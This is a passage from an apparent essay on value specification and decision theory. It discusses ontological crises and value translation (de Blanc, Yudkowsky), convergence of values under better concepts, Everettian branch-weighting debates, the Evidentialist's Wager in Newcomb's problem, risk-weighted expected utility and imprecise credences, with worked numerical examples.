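The proposal doesn't require anti-realism. If a correct decision rule exists, the donor doesn't know for certain which it is, so she can still spread her credence over bundles with different rules. If none exists, bundles can describe what she cares about now and what she might come to endorse, and she is unsure where her own reflection would lead. Realism affects what the trustee should do once someone has good evidence that a particular rule is correct, because a realist would then want a strong reason for keeping any other rule.

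### Folding everything into one utility function

The most serious objection to this scheme is that a rich enough utility function makes the other parts unnecessary. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a utility function can express any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of outcomes, even when the outcomes are entire histories of what an agent does and observes. If the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the utility of each can be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every outcome *n* that ranks below it. When *x* ranks below *y*, everything below *x* is also below *y*, so the sum for *y* includes every term in the sum for *x* plus the term for *x* itself, and *y* gets the higher utility.

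Bundle B looks easy to fold. When each option has a chance *p* of helping *n* beings and otherwise helps nobody, ranking options by *p*² × *n* gives the same order as ranking them by its square root, *p* × √*n*. So in such choices the donor behaves exactly like someone who maximises expected utility and whose utility is the square root of the number helped. On that scale, R is worth about 1.4 and S is worth 10.

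The donor and the person with square-root utility can choose differently when some of the help is guaranteed. Suppose the donor counts guaranteed help in full and squares only the chance of helping more. A programme that is sure to help 100 beings, with a 50% chance of helping another 100, is worth 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 125 to her, so she would rather be sure of helping 130. The person with square-root utility prefers the gamble, since 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √200 is about 12.1 and √130 is about 11.4. No other utility function of the number helped would reproduce all the donor's choices, because matching her choices in the simpler gambles already requires the square root, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

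Folding bundle B completely into a utility function requires redescribing the outcomes, so that helping 100 beings after losing a gamble counts as a different outcome from helping 100 for certain. Such redescriptions are sometimes reasonable. A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* imagines buying a used sedan for $10,000, paying $5 to swap it for a motorcycle and another $5 to swap that for a sports car, and then selling the sports car for $9,995. He has lost $15 and has no vehicle, which looks like the result of circular preferences, but he got to drive all three. If any redescription is allowed, however, every pattern of choice will fit some utility function, and the claim that a person maximises utility no longer rules anything out.

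Folding also hides differences that matter to anyone who wants to help. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, a bidder at an auction values the chocolate he prefers at €40 and the other kind at €30. The announcer happens to mention the number 60 or the number 0, which pushes his bid up or down by €10. A "rational" bidder who enjoys naming prices close to the number he has heard will make the same bids if that enjoyment is the right strength. Yet a friend who stopped the announcer from mentioning numbers would save the biased bidder from a mistake but deprive the rational one of a small pleasure. The donor's trustee has the same problem, because the donor's choices alone don't show whether she endorses her risk weighting or regrets it.

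*What are biases anyway* observes that one can usually redescribe a bias as belonging to a different part of an agent. This is a problem for the four-part proposal too. If behaviour doesn't show where the utility function ends and the decision rule begins, it isn't enough to divide someone's values into the four parts. The evidence has to come partly from what people say about their choices and how they respond to new information.

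A folded function is also most likely to go wrong when new information arrives. It can imitate bundle C by giving each joined being a tenth of the usual value, which again makes R worth 20. But if the members of a group separated and lived apart, a donor with bundle C would count ten subjects, while the folded function would still give them the value of one. Similarly, if the donor with bundle D reflected carefully and decided to keep her risk weighting, she would switch to S, but a function that recorded R as worth 160.4 would still rank R above S. A richer function could have an entry for every such discovery, but filling in the entries would require knowing what the donor counts, how she treats risk and how she wants to be corrected.

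Even complete folding wouldn't remove the need for a decision rule. Economists usually treat preference as basic and define utilities by the principle that people prefer options with higher expected utility. Schwarz (2017) replies that expected utility can be causal or evidential, and that each kind gives a different notion of preference. In Newcomb's problem, two people who attach the same utility to every sum of money can still take different numbers of boxes because they follow different decision rules.

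Finally, the proof that a ranking has a utility function assumes that the ranking is complete. Hibbard contrasts a voter who knows two candidates and judges them equally suited to office with one who knows nothing about either and so has made no such judgement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises utility representations for neglecting the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Giving every outcome a single number would force a ranking on people who have none. U, the first part of the bundle, has the same defect if it must be one function. A person with incomparable options could instead have a set of utility functions, and count one outcome as better than another only when every function ranks it higher.

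## Ontologies, and what happens to values when they change

People sometimes give up the concepts they use to describe the world. Doctors once explained disease by curses, later by miasmas, and now explain much of it by bacteria. If a person has stated her values in terms of concepts she later abandons, it may be unclear how those values apply to the world as she now understands it. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

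In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins and pets, and its utility function takes lists of these objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with one from particle physics. The new model contains only particles, so the utility function receives an input it can't process and the robot crashes, even though the house is still full of coins.

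### Souls and selves

Suppose a woman gives money to missionaries because she wants them to save souls. If she concludes that there are no souls, her utility function is still defined, but it counts zero souls saved in every outcome, so all her options tie. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* treats the loss of faith in God as a clear human case, because a believer's goals can suddenly seem obsolete or even nonsensical. Dai doubts that the crisis is severe, because the believer can still divide the world into gods, herself, other people and dumb matter, with the number of gods set to zero. That seems right for a believer who also cared whether people were hungry, but less convincing for the woman who funds missionaries, who has to work out whether she cared about souls or about the people she thought had them.

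Personal identity causes a different problem, because the concept of a self may turn out to be vague rather than empty. A person can be selfish by treating whatever her mental model labels "self" differently from everything else, but a list of particles contains neither that label nor an entry for how much pain someone feels. Dai thinks people mostly avoid the difficulty by keeping their everyday concepts and using physics only for special calculations. This works while minds and bodies come in familiar forms. But if a machine were about to make two exact copies of a selfish man and destroy the original, he could know every physical fact and still not know which future was best for him.

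### De Blanc's method of translation

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* gives a procedure for simple cases. It uses a map, φ, that runs backwards from the new model to the old one. For each state *s* of the new model, φ gives a probability distribution over the states of the old model, and the utility of *s* is the average of the old utilities with those probabilities as weights:

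U_new(*s*) = the sum, over all old states *o*, of φ(*o* given *s*) × U_old(*o*)

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc ignores the names of the states and looks only at structure, which means how each action changes the state and what the agent observes in each state. A second map, ψ, runs from the old model to the new one. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. One can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the prediction back, and compare it with what the new model predicts directly. The best maps minimise the total mismatch:

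Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here Tˣ contains the chances of each next state after action *x*, A contains the chances of each observation, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero when they are identical. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in the observation terms, which makes the matrices the wrong size. This version follows the paper's text.)

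Suppose an agent wants its room to be warm. Its old model has two states, warm with utility 1 and cold with utility 0. Heating always makes the room warm and cooling always makes it cold. A warm room feels warm 90% of the time, and a cold room feels warm 10% of the time. The new model has three states, in which the particles in the room move fast, at medium speed or slowly. Heating always leads to fast particles and cooling always leads to slow ones.

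| New state | How often it feels warm | Weight on old "warm" | Weight on old "cold" | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Matching the effects of heating and cooling pairs fast with warm and slow with cold. If φ gives the medium state a weight of *q* on "warm", the old model predicts that that state will feel warm with probability 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), which equals 50% when *q* is 0.5. These maps make every mismatch zero, and no other maps do.

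De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A search program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave utility 1 to the right-hand end of the longer corridor and 0 to every other square, as one would hope. De Blanc also reports that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this overstates the result, since the middle square of the five comes back as itself only about 28% of the time.

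### Where the method fails

An agent's old and new models can match perfectly in structure and still leave its values undetermined. Suppose each model has two states, the only action switches between them, and the agent observes the same thing in both states. There are then two ways to map the old states onto the new ones, and both fit perfectly. If the agent valued only one of the old states, one map assigns all that value to the first new state and the other assigns it all to the second, and nothing in the method favours either map.

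New utilities are averages of old ones, so they cannot fall outside the old range. An agent that discovered a kind of suffering worse than anything in its old model could not assign it a utility below the old minimum.

The method also depends heavily on appearances. De Blanc rejects defining an agent's goals over its own sensations, because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the agent's builders want in the world. Yet φ uses only observations and the effects of actions. The medium state gets half the value of the fast one because it feels warm half the time, which isn't obviously a reason to value it half as much. A robot puppy that behaved just like a real one would probably get the same value as a happy dog, although Alfred, the owner in Carlsmith's example, wanted a puppy with feelings.

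De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, requires the agent to keep the same sensors and the same possible actions, and needs too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, the search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change could improve. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes de Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt and points to the wider open question of which kinds of change to a model should leave its answers the same.

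### Utility functions with gaps

A person can be unsure how to value an outcome even when her concepts haven't changed. Dai thinks human utility functions are partial, so for some outcomes they return "I don't know". For Dai this happens when the number of people in an outcome becomes unimaginably large. The function might instead return an essentially random number, which would be worse because nobody would notice that the answer was missing.

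Expected utility theory has no standard way of handling a missing value. Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one that the chooser can't evaluate, and the alternative is worth 8 for certain. If the unknown outcome is worth *u*, the gamble is worth 9 + 0.1*u*, which is more than 8 whenever *u* is above −10. She can therefore choose the gamble if she is sure that *u* is above −10, but if she can't tell whether it is, she can't use expected utility to decide.

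Counting the unknown outcome as zero makes her choice depend on where her utility scale has its zero. On the original scale, the gamble is worth 9 and the alternative 8, so she gambles. If she first adds 20 to every known utility, which shouldn't affect any decision, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 and the alternative 28, so she chooses the alternative. Ignoring the unknown outcome and dividing by the remaining 90% probability avoids this problem, but amounts to assuming that the outcome is worth 10 on the original scale. As with incomparable options, it seems better to use a set of utility functions, one for each way of filling the gap that she finds credible.

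An ontological crisis can create many such gaps at once. De Blanc suggests that, instead of translating between models, one could use a single model in which only some states have utilities and ask how to extend the utility function to the rest.

### Rescuing a utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky advises that discovering what things consist of should not, by default, change what we value. Imagine people who value warmth in the world for its own sake, whether or not they feel it. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles gives these people no pleasant feeling, and some despair because they think there is no real heat. Yudkowsky would tell them that hot water is as hot as it ever was. When X turns out to consist of Y, they should start by feeling about Y as they felt about X. It can help to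 ask what they would have valued if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested it was upsetting.

The rule needs more judgement when an old concept covered several things. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, they would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. They might also have held a false theory, such as that heat is a fluid called caloric, which makes warmth good. Yudkowsky recommends going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory. It would be silly to look instead for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. Likewise, someone who thought that goodness was whatever God commands, and who loses her faith, can go back to her moral feelings instead of looking for a substitute God.

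The woman who funds missionaries could do the same and return to whatever concern for people made their souls seem important. But rewinding may discard too much. The belief that everyone has equal rights developed partly from the belief that God created all souls equal, and few people who now reject that religious belief would want to give up their belief in equal rights. Yudkowsky leaves open which explicit moral theories a person should keep.

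He also admits that consistency doesn't require anyone to follow his advice. A person who stopped caring about heat would be as consistent as one who valued moving particles, so he appeals to what a confused person finds attractive before she has settled on any rules. Dai is less optimistic, because evolution put our concepts together haphazardly and there may be no way of translating them that is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness. One of Dai's readers thinks the problem is instead that too many translations would agree with our values in familiar cases. The two-state switch supports this view, since it has two perfect translations with opposite values.

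### Fixing the unit

Even when it is clear what the new concepts refer to, the translation can leave a number open. Recall the donor who chooses between option S, which is certain to help 100 separate beings, and option R, which has a 1% chance of helping 20,000 beings in joined groups of ten. Suppose she starts with bundle A, which counts beings, and then adopts the ontology of bundle C, in which each joined group is one subject. R might now help 2,000 subjects. To compare it with S, she has to decide how much helping one group matters relative to helping one separate being. If the ratio is *k*, R is worth

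0.01 × 2,000 × *k* = 20*k*

and S is still worth 100. When *k* is 1, R is worth 20 and she chooses S. The options tie when *k* is 5. If a group counts for ten beings, R is worth 200, exactly as in bundle A, and the new ontology makes no difference to her choice.

The number *k* is a ratio between two kinds of benefit within one utility function, so choosing it isn't harmless in the way that choosing a unit for the whole function is. Multiplying every utility by ten would change R and S alike.

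Yudkowsky's default doesn't settle the ratio. Ten beings have turned out to form one group, so perhaps the group inherits the value of all ten. But if she valued each being *as a subject*, the group inherits the value of one. De Blanc's method would favour a ratio of ten, because helping a group looks just like what she used to call helping ten beings. A donor who had always thought of groups as single subjects might find a ratio of one more natural. A specification of bundle C therefore has to include the ratio as well as the concept. The first description of the bundle assumed a ratio of one.

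### Whether better concepts bring values together

If values can be translated into new concepts in more than one way, people who learn the same facts may end up with more similar values or more different ones. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Richard Ngo proposes understanding moral realism in these terms. At the realist end of his spectrum, people who start with very different values end up with similar ones as their ontologies improve, perhaps because they were describing parts of the same thing. At the anti-realist end, tiny differences in starting values, or in how people translate them, lead to very different final values.

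Ngo's example of convergence involves an egoist, who cares only about his own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who counts everyone's pleasure equally. Both come to accept Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. This changes little for the utilitarian, but Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist will start to value the experiences of people who are partly him, which moves him towards the utilitarian.

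To illustrate how values can diverge, he imagines two deontologists, people who judge acts by moral rules, who start with nearly the same values and both make large sacrifices to avoid coercing anyone. They come to see a person as a collection of subagents that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. They must then decide whether it counts as coercion when the moral subagent uses guilt to control the others. One decides that only coercion of other people matters and goes on forcing herself to do her duty. The other wants to avoid inner coercion too, so she lets her moral side push her less.

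Both examples depend on what counts as a reasonable translation, and the egoist's case is not as clear as it seems. According to *Never forget where you came from*, a summary of Parfit's argument, psychological continuity and connectedness, which weaken over time, could justify special concern for our future selves. On the Moderate View they do justify it, while on the Extreme View nothing does.

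Suppose the egoist used to give a weight of 1 to his pleasure today, 1 to his pleasure at eighty and 0 to a close friend's pleasure. On the Moderate View, he might change these weights to 1, 0.4 and 0.05. The utilitarian gives all three a weight of 1, so his weight for his friend is now slightly closer to hers, but his weight for his old age is much further away. On the Extreme View, he might extend his concern to everyone or stop caring about his future. Parfit's argument doesn't determine which of these responses is right, and it isn't clear that requiring the response to be "reasonable" would determine it either.

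Ngo recognises that much depends on what counts as a "reasonable" translation. Without some limit, a person could pretend to have the old ontology and carry on as before, and values would never have to converge. He responds by asking whether people's standards of rationality converge as their ontologies improve. If they do, a reasonable translation is one that fits the standards they converge on. If the standards diverge, any translation is allowed. But people also have to translate their standards of rationality into new concepts, and Ngo wants them to do so by balancing the old standards against the new. That makes the account circular, though perhaps not viciously so. It also gives little help to someone who has to choose before any convergence.

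Ngo expects more convergence about rationality than about morality, partly because of arguments that irrational agents lose. For example, a bookmaker can sometimes offer a person with inconsistent preferences a series of bets that she accepts one by one but that together guarantee she loses money. Such arguments can exclude translations that make a person's choices inconsistent. They don't settle Ngo's own cases, because both deontologists can be consistent, and so can an egoist on any of the responses above. They also don't refute someone who says she still values souls although the concept is meaningless, unless this leads her to accept bad bets.

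### Preferences in a branching universe

Ngo also thinks that ignoring small probabilities would seem much less reasonable if every possible outcome happened somewhere. According to the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branches of the universe. Each branch has a weight, which the Born rule treats as a probability. David Deutsch and David Wallace argue that a rational person who accepts the theory must maximise expected utility, using these weights as her probabilities.

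Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, replies that the new ontology gives people something new to care about. The alternative outcomes of a choice, which are mere possibilities in a single world, are all real in a branching one, so a person can have preferences about the whole collection, including how fair it is to the people in it.

In Price's example, a shark bites off his right leg, and a clinic offers to copy his left leg and attach the copy. He would accept a small risk of losing both legs. Then he learns that the clinic copies his entire body and takes the leg from the copy, who wakes up with no legs. The operation now seems much worse, and learning that the other patient is in a branch with a very low weight doesn't help. We normally disregard an unlucky version of ourselves because he will probably never exist, but in a branching universe he certainly will.

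Suppose an operation leads to a benefit of 10 in branches with a total weight of 0.99 and a harm of 200 in the rest. Its weighted value is 9.9 − 2 = 7.9, so it is worth doing if branches are weighted by the Born rule. Someone who refuses to severely harm a few of her successors to benefit most of them will still decline.

In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace (2009) argues that a rational person has no such choice. He begins with two bets on a measurement with two equally weighted results. One bet pays a prize on the first result, and the other pays the same prize on the second. If the person's successors erase the record of which result occurred, both bets leave the universe in the same physical state. So if she doesn't mind the erasure and cares only about the final state, she must be indifferent between the bets. For unequal weights, such as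 two thirds and one third, he splits the heavier branch into two equal parts and repeats the argument. Further axioms extend the result to all bets.

Wallace replies to Price that a person moved by the suffering in unlucky branches can give bad outcomes a much lower utility and still follow the Born rule. He allows that learning about the branches might lead people to change their utilities this way, though he doesn't feel inclined to do so. Someone who instead refuses to accept any severe harm, however small the weight of its branch, violates an axiom of continuity, which requires that very small changes to two options don't reverse a preference between them. Wallace defends the axiom by arguing that no physical agent can distinguish options with unlimited precision.

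This deals with the operation but not with another of Price's examples. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would choose the equal division, although the unequal one leaves nobody with less. If the seven recipients are in seven different branches, no utility function that rises with the money in each branch can favour equality, so lowering the utility of bad outcomes won't help. The parent would have to treat "$1,000 while the others get more" as a separate, worse outcome. Wallace accepts some redescriptions of this sort, but points out that decision theory would be impossible if the value of every reward depended on how it came about.

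Without redescription, the equal division violates Wallace's axiom of diachronic consistency. Six successors would prefer the unequal division and the seventh wouldn't mind it, so the axiom requires the parent to prefer it too. Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, replies that it isn't irrational to have a concern that none of one's successors will share. People who follow the Born rule have such a concern, since they care about the weights of branches before a measurement and their successors don't afterwards. Wallace accepts that isolated conflicts between present and future selves needn't be irrational. He argues that branching happens trillions of times a second, so the conflict would be constant and make it impossible to act. But nobody makes decisions that often, as Finkelstein notes, and an occasional preference for equality wouldn't stop anyone from acting.

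*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) also argues that the axioms need very convincing support, and results can't easily provide it. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) observes that whatever rule of rationality one recommends, a branching universe will always contain people who break it and succeed. Wallace replies to such worries that some people are always unlucky, and that a rational strategy can tell us not to care about those cases. But Price and Wallace's disagreement is about whether to care about them.

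## Decision rules, and uncertainty about them

People can share their utilities, concepts and evidence and still choose differently, as the donors with bundles A and B do. They may disagree about which probabilities belong in an expected value, whether to take a plain average, or whether thin evidence supports a single probability. Someone who is unsure which decision rule is right has to work out how much that doubt should affect her choice.

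### Causal and evidential decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, a closed box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and an open box holds $1,000. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both, and the agent cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally.

According to evidential decision theory, she should choose the option that gives her the best evidence of a good outcome. According to causal decision theory, she should choose the option that does most to cause one. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, express the difference as a choice between two probabilities, with V standing for the value of an outcome:

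Evidential value of A = the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given A) × V(*o*)

Causal value of A = the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(if she did A, *o* would happen) × V(*o*)

The formulas agree for the walker with the umbrella, because taking an umbrella neither changes the weather nor is evidence about it. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full. The evidential value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and that of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so evidential theory favours taking one box by $979,000.

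But the predictor has already acted, and nothing she does now can change what is in the closed box. If *q* is her credence that it is full, taking that box alone has a causal value of *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both has a causal value $1,000 higher. Causal theory therefore favours taking both, whatever *q* is.

The disagreement doesn't depend on an uncanny predictor. With these prizes, evidential theory favours one box as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

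### Weighing the two theories

Suppose the agent has credence *c* in evidential theory and gives the rest to causal theory. If she weighs each theory's stakes by her credence in it, she takes one box when

*c* × $979,000 > (1 − *c*) × $1,000

which holds once *c* is above 1 in 980, or about 0.1%. Even someone who is 99.8% confident in causal theory should then take one box.

The diner had no obvious way to compare the stakes of her two moral views. Comparing stakes is easier for the two decision theories, because they disagree about probabilities and not about how good the outcomes are. MacAskill and colleagues therefore give both theories the same value function. If a moral theory supplies the values, no further conversion is needed. If the values have to come from the agent's own preferences, MacAskill and colleagues construct the shared function using a theorem by James Joyce.

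Whether she should weigh the theories at all is more controversial. MacAskill's main argument is that people's judgements seem to follow the stakes. Imagine a predictor that is never wrong. In one case, the open box contains a stick of gum, and the closed box contains a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor expected her to take it alone. Taking only the closed box seems right. In another case, the open box contains a million doses, and the closed box contains a million doses and a stick of gum on the same condition. Taking both boxes seems right. Evidential theory favours taking one box in both cases and causal theory favours taking two, so neither theory explains both judgements. An agent who weighs the theories would make both judgements, because in each case she follows the theory on which a million doses are at stake.

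For another argument, suppose an agent faces a choice on which many lives depend, and she is unsure which decision theory is correct. A time machine delivers a book that proves which one is, and reading it costs $5. It would be reckless not to buy the book. Yet each theory implies that she would do better to save the $5 and follow that theory straight away, so her reason to buy the book comes from her uncertainty between them.

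Both arguments appeal to intuition, and MacAskill and colleagues regard the question as open. They accept that doubts about weighing the theories can start the same regress as doubts about any other metanormative rule. They also point out a problem with the word "ought". Writers on moral uncertainty often say that a person ought to hedge in the rational sense of "ought", not the moral one. Decision theories are already about the rational sense, so hedging between them requires a further sense.

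### The Evidentialist's Wager

The stakes can be less lopsided than $979,000 to $1,000. Suppose the open box contains one dose of the cure and the closed box contains ten or none, with a 99% accurate predictor. On evidential theory, taking one box saves 9.9 lives in expectation and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. On causal theory, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only the closed box. An agent with 1% credence in evidential theory and 99% in causal theory should take both, since 0.01 × 8.8 is far less than 0.99 × 1.

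The wager starts from the observation that she is probably not alone. In a large enough world, many people reason much as she does and face similar choices. If she takes one box, this is evidence that they will too, and an altruist cares about the lives they save as well as the lives she saves. This raises the evidential stakes but leaves the causal stakes alone, because her choice doesn't affect theirs. Suppose *N* other people face the same boxes, and her taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by one percentage point. The evidential stakes are then

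8.8 × (1 + 0.01 × *N*)

If her credence in evidential theory is 1%, she should take one box once these stakes exceed 99 lives, which happens when *N* is above 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, so only a tiny fraction of those people would have to resemble her. They conclude that an altruist should usually follow evidential theory even if she thinks causal theory is much more likely. The argument applies equally to any other theory that accounts for such correlations, such as functional decision theory, which evaluates the output of a decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. It doesn't apply to an egoist, who has no reason to count other people's doses.

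The wager requires some credence in evidential theory, and having none is hard to justify when well-informed theorists disagree. A more serious worry is that a tiny credence can be enough. If ten billion people were correlated with her to the same small degree, she would need a credence of only about one in 880 million. MacAskill and colleagues argue for hedging when credences "aren't very different", but a rule that multiplies credence by stakes has no such limit.

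The common scale isn't itself biased toward evidential theory, because the evidential stakes can also be lower on it. Some other ways of comparing theories are biased. If we decided that an extra unit of welfare in a world with one person matters equally on average and total utilitarianism, total utilitarianism would have much higher stakes in any large population and would almost always prevail. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which the evidential stakes are lower. The open box holds $10,000 for charity and the closed box may hold $20,000. The agent's evil twin, who always chooses as she does, faces boxes with half as much money, which he will give to an organisation that exactly undoes the charity's work. Causal theory favours taking both boxes by $10,000, while evidential theory favours taking only the closed box by $4,800. Without the twin, the evidential figure would be $9,600,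 which is already slightly below the causal one. The wager therefore depends heavily on which correlations exist.

Some agents might tend to do the opposite of what she does. MacAskill and colleagues think such agents are rarer than those who resemble her, since she has no reason to think she is unusual. If agents who do the opposite were more common, evidential theory would recommend taking both boxes, but its stakes would still be higher.

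Agents like the evil twin, who reason as she does but have opposed values, are harder to dismiss. MacAskill and colleagues say that it would be a striking coincidence if so many correlations together lowered the evidential stakes. But she has to act on her credences, not on the actual numbers. If she thinks allies are as likely to outnumber enemies as enemies are to outnumber allies, by the same margins, the expected effects cancel and the stakes return to 8.8 lives. The wager therefore needs a positive reason to expect more allies than enemies. There may be one, because creatures that evolved under similar pressures probably agree about some things, such as that suffering is bad.

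An infinite universe would contain infinitely many copies of her, and infinitely many people would get doses whichever option the copies chose. In ordinary arithmetic ten times infinity is no more than infinity, so counting doses doesn't support the wager. One solution is to compare expected value within larger and larger regions around the agent, and to prefer an option if it does better in every region beyond a certain size. The evidential stakes then grow without limit while the causal stakes stay the same, so any credence above zero in evidential theory is enough for the wager to succeed. However, this method's ranking can change when people swap places, even if nobody's welfare changes. That conflicts with the principle that one world is at least as good as another if the same people exist in both and each is at least as well off in the first. Amanda Askell has shown that this principle,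 together with other plausible assumptions, makes many infinite worlds incomparable, and someone who accepts that result can resist the wager.

### Risk-weighted utility

Causal and evidential theorists both take a plain probability-weighted average of utilities. The donor with bundle B doesn't, because she squares the chance of success. Her rule is a case of risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak treats decision theory as an account of consistency between people's ends and the means they choose. A risk-weighted agent must also decide how much weight to give worse possibilities relative to better ones.

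To apply the rule, list an option's outcomes from the worst, *x*₁, to the best, *x*ₙ. Then

REU = u(*x*₁) + the sum, for *i* from 2 to *n*, of *r*(P(at least as good as *x*ᵢ)) × (u(*x*ᵢ) − u(*x*ᵢ₋₁))

The agent counts the worst outcome in full and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is her chance of doing at least that well. The risk function *r* never decreases, and it satisfies *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. In bundle B, *r*(*p*) = *p*², so option R is worth only 2.

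Suppose a third programme has a 20% chance of helping nobody, a 50% chance of helping 100 beings and a 30% chance of helping 300. The donor with bundle A values it at 140 and prefers it to helping 100 for certain. The donor with bundle B values it at 0.8² × 100 + 0.3² × 200 = 82, so she prefers helping 100 for certain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers to show why a theory might need *r* as well as *u*. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys every cup equally but cares a great deal about having at least one. Both would rather have one cup than a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility theory has to attribute both preferences to a second cup being worth less than the first, although this is true only of the first drinker.

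Maurice Allais found a pattern of preferences that expected utility theory can't represent. In the version below, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The utilities are 0 for winning nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, and *r*(*p*) = *p*².

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, first choice | $1m | $1m | $1m | 1 | 1 |
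| Risky, first choice | $0 | $5m | $1m | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Safe, second choice | $1m | $1m | $0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Risky, second choice | $0 | $5m | $0 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

Most people prefer the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second, which matches the risk-weighted figures. No utilities could make expected utility match these preferences, because tickets 12–100 add the same amount to both options within each choice, so the gap between safe and risky is the same in both choices.

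A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews identifies three responses. One can reject expected utility theory (as Buchak does), call the common preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes, for instance by counting "nothing, and regret at having given up a certain million" as worse than plain nothing. People who call the preferences irrational usually appeal to the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options have the same result in some circumstances, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is.

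Violating the principle can lead an agent to refuse free information. Suppose she faces the first choice, but can wait to learn whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the safe option is worth 1 and the risky one is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will take the risk. Before looking, though, she prefers the safe option. If she can foresee this change in her preference, she will want to commit to the safe option now rather than wait.

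Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Briggs adds that risk-weighted agents lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions. Buchak thinks their arguments fail but accepts that they reveal some disadvantages. Refusing free information looks like a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that the donor with bundle B is confused about what she wants. She can consistently care about the spread of a whole plan's possible results, as long as she can keep to the plan.

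### Imprecise credences

So far, everyone has had exact probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. With a $100 prize for a correct bet on one draw, most people would rather bet on red than on black. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires a credence in black below one third and the second requires one above it, so no single credence fits both.

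An agent with imprecise credences has a set of probability functions, containing every one that she thinks her evidence allows. Her probability for black, for example, might range from 0 to two thirds. She then needs a rule for choosing when the functions rank her options differently. Under the maximality rule, which *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* traces to Amartya Sen, she may choose any option as long as no other available option has a higher expected value on every function in the set. The same requirement, that an option do better across the whole range, left one donor unable to rank R against S.

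Maximality allows all four of Ellsberg's bets, so it permits the common choices without explaining them. A more cautious rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected value, does give the common preferences. Under it, betting on red is worth $33 and betting on black nothing, while "black or yellow" is worth $67 and "red or yellow" only $33. Isaac Levi's rule is also stricter than maximality, because it permits only options that at least one function ranks first. Suppose three options are worth 10, 4 and 0 on one function, and 0, 4 and 10 on the only other function. Maximality permits all three, but Levi's rule excludes the middle option.

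*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that maximality ignores too much. If A is far better than B on nearly every function in the set and slightly worse on one outlier, the rule treats them like an evenly balanced pair. That is hard to defend when it is vague which functions belong in the set, since a single borderline function can decide whether two options are comparable.

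Adam Elga's objection concerns decisions made one after another. A coin has an unknown bias, and an agent's credence in heads covers everything from 0 to 1. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The expected value of each bet could be anything from −$10 to $15, so maximality lets her refuse A and then B. But accepting both would have guaranteed her $5. An agent with a precise credence never refuses both, because the two expected values add up to $5 and at least one must be positive.

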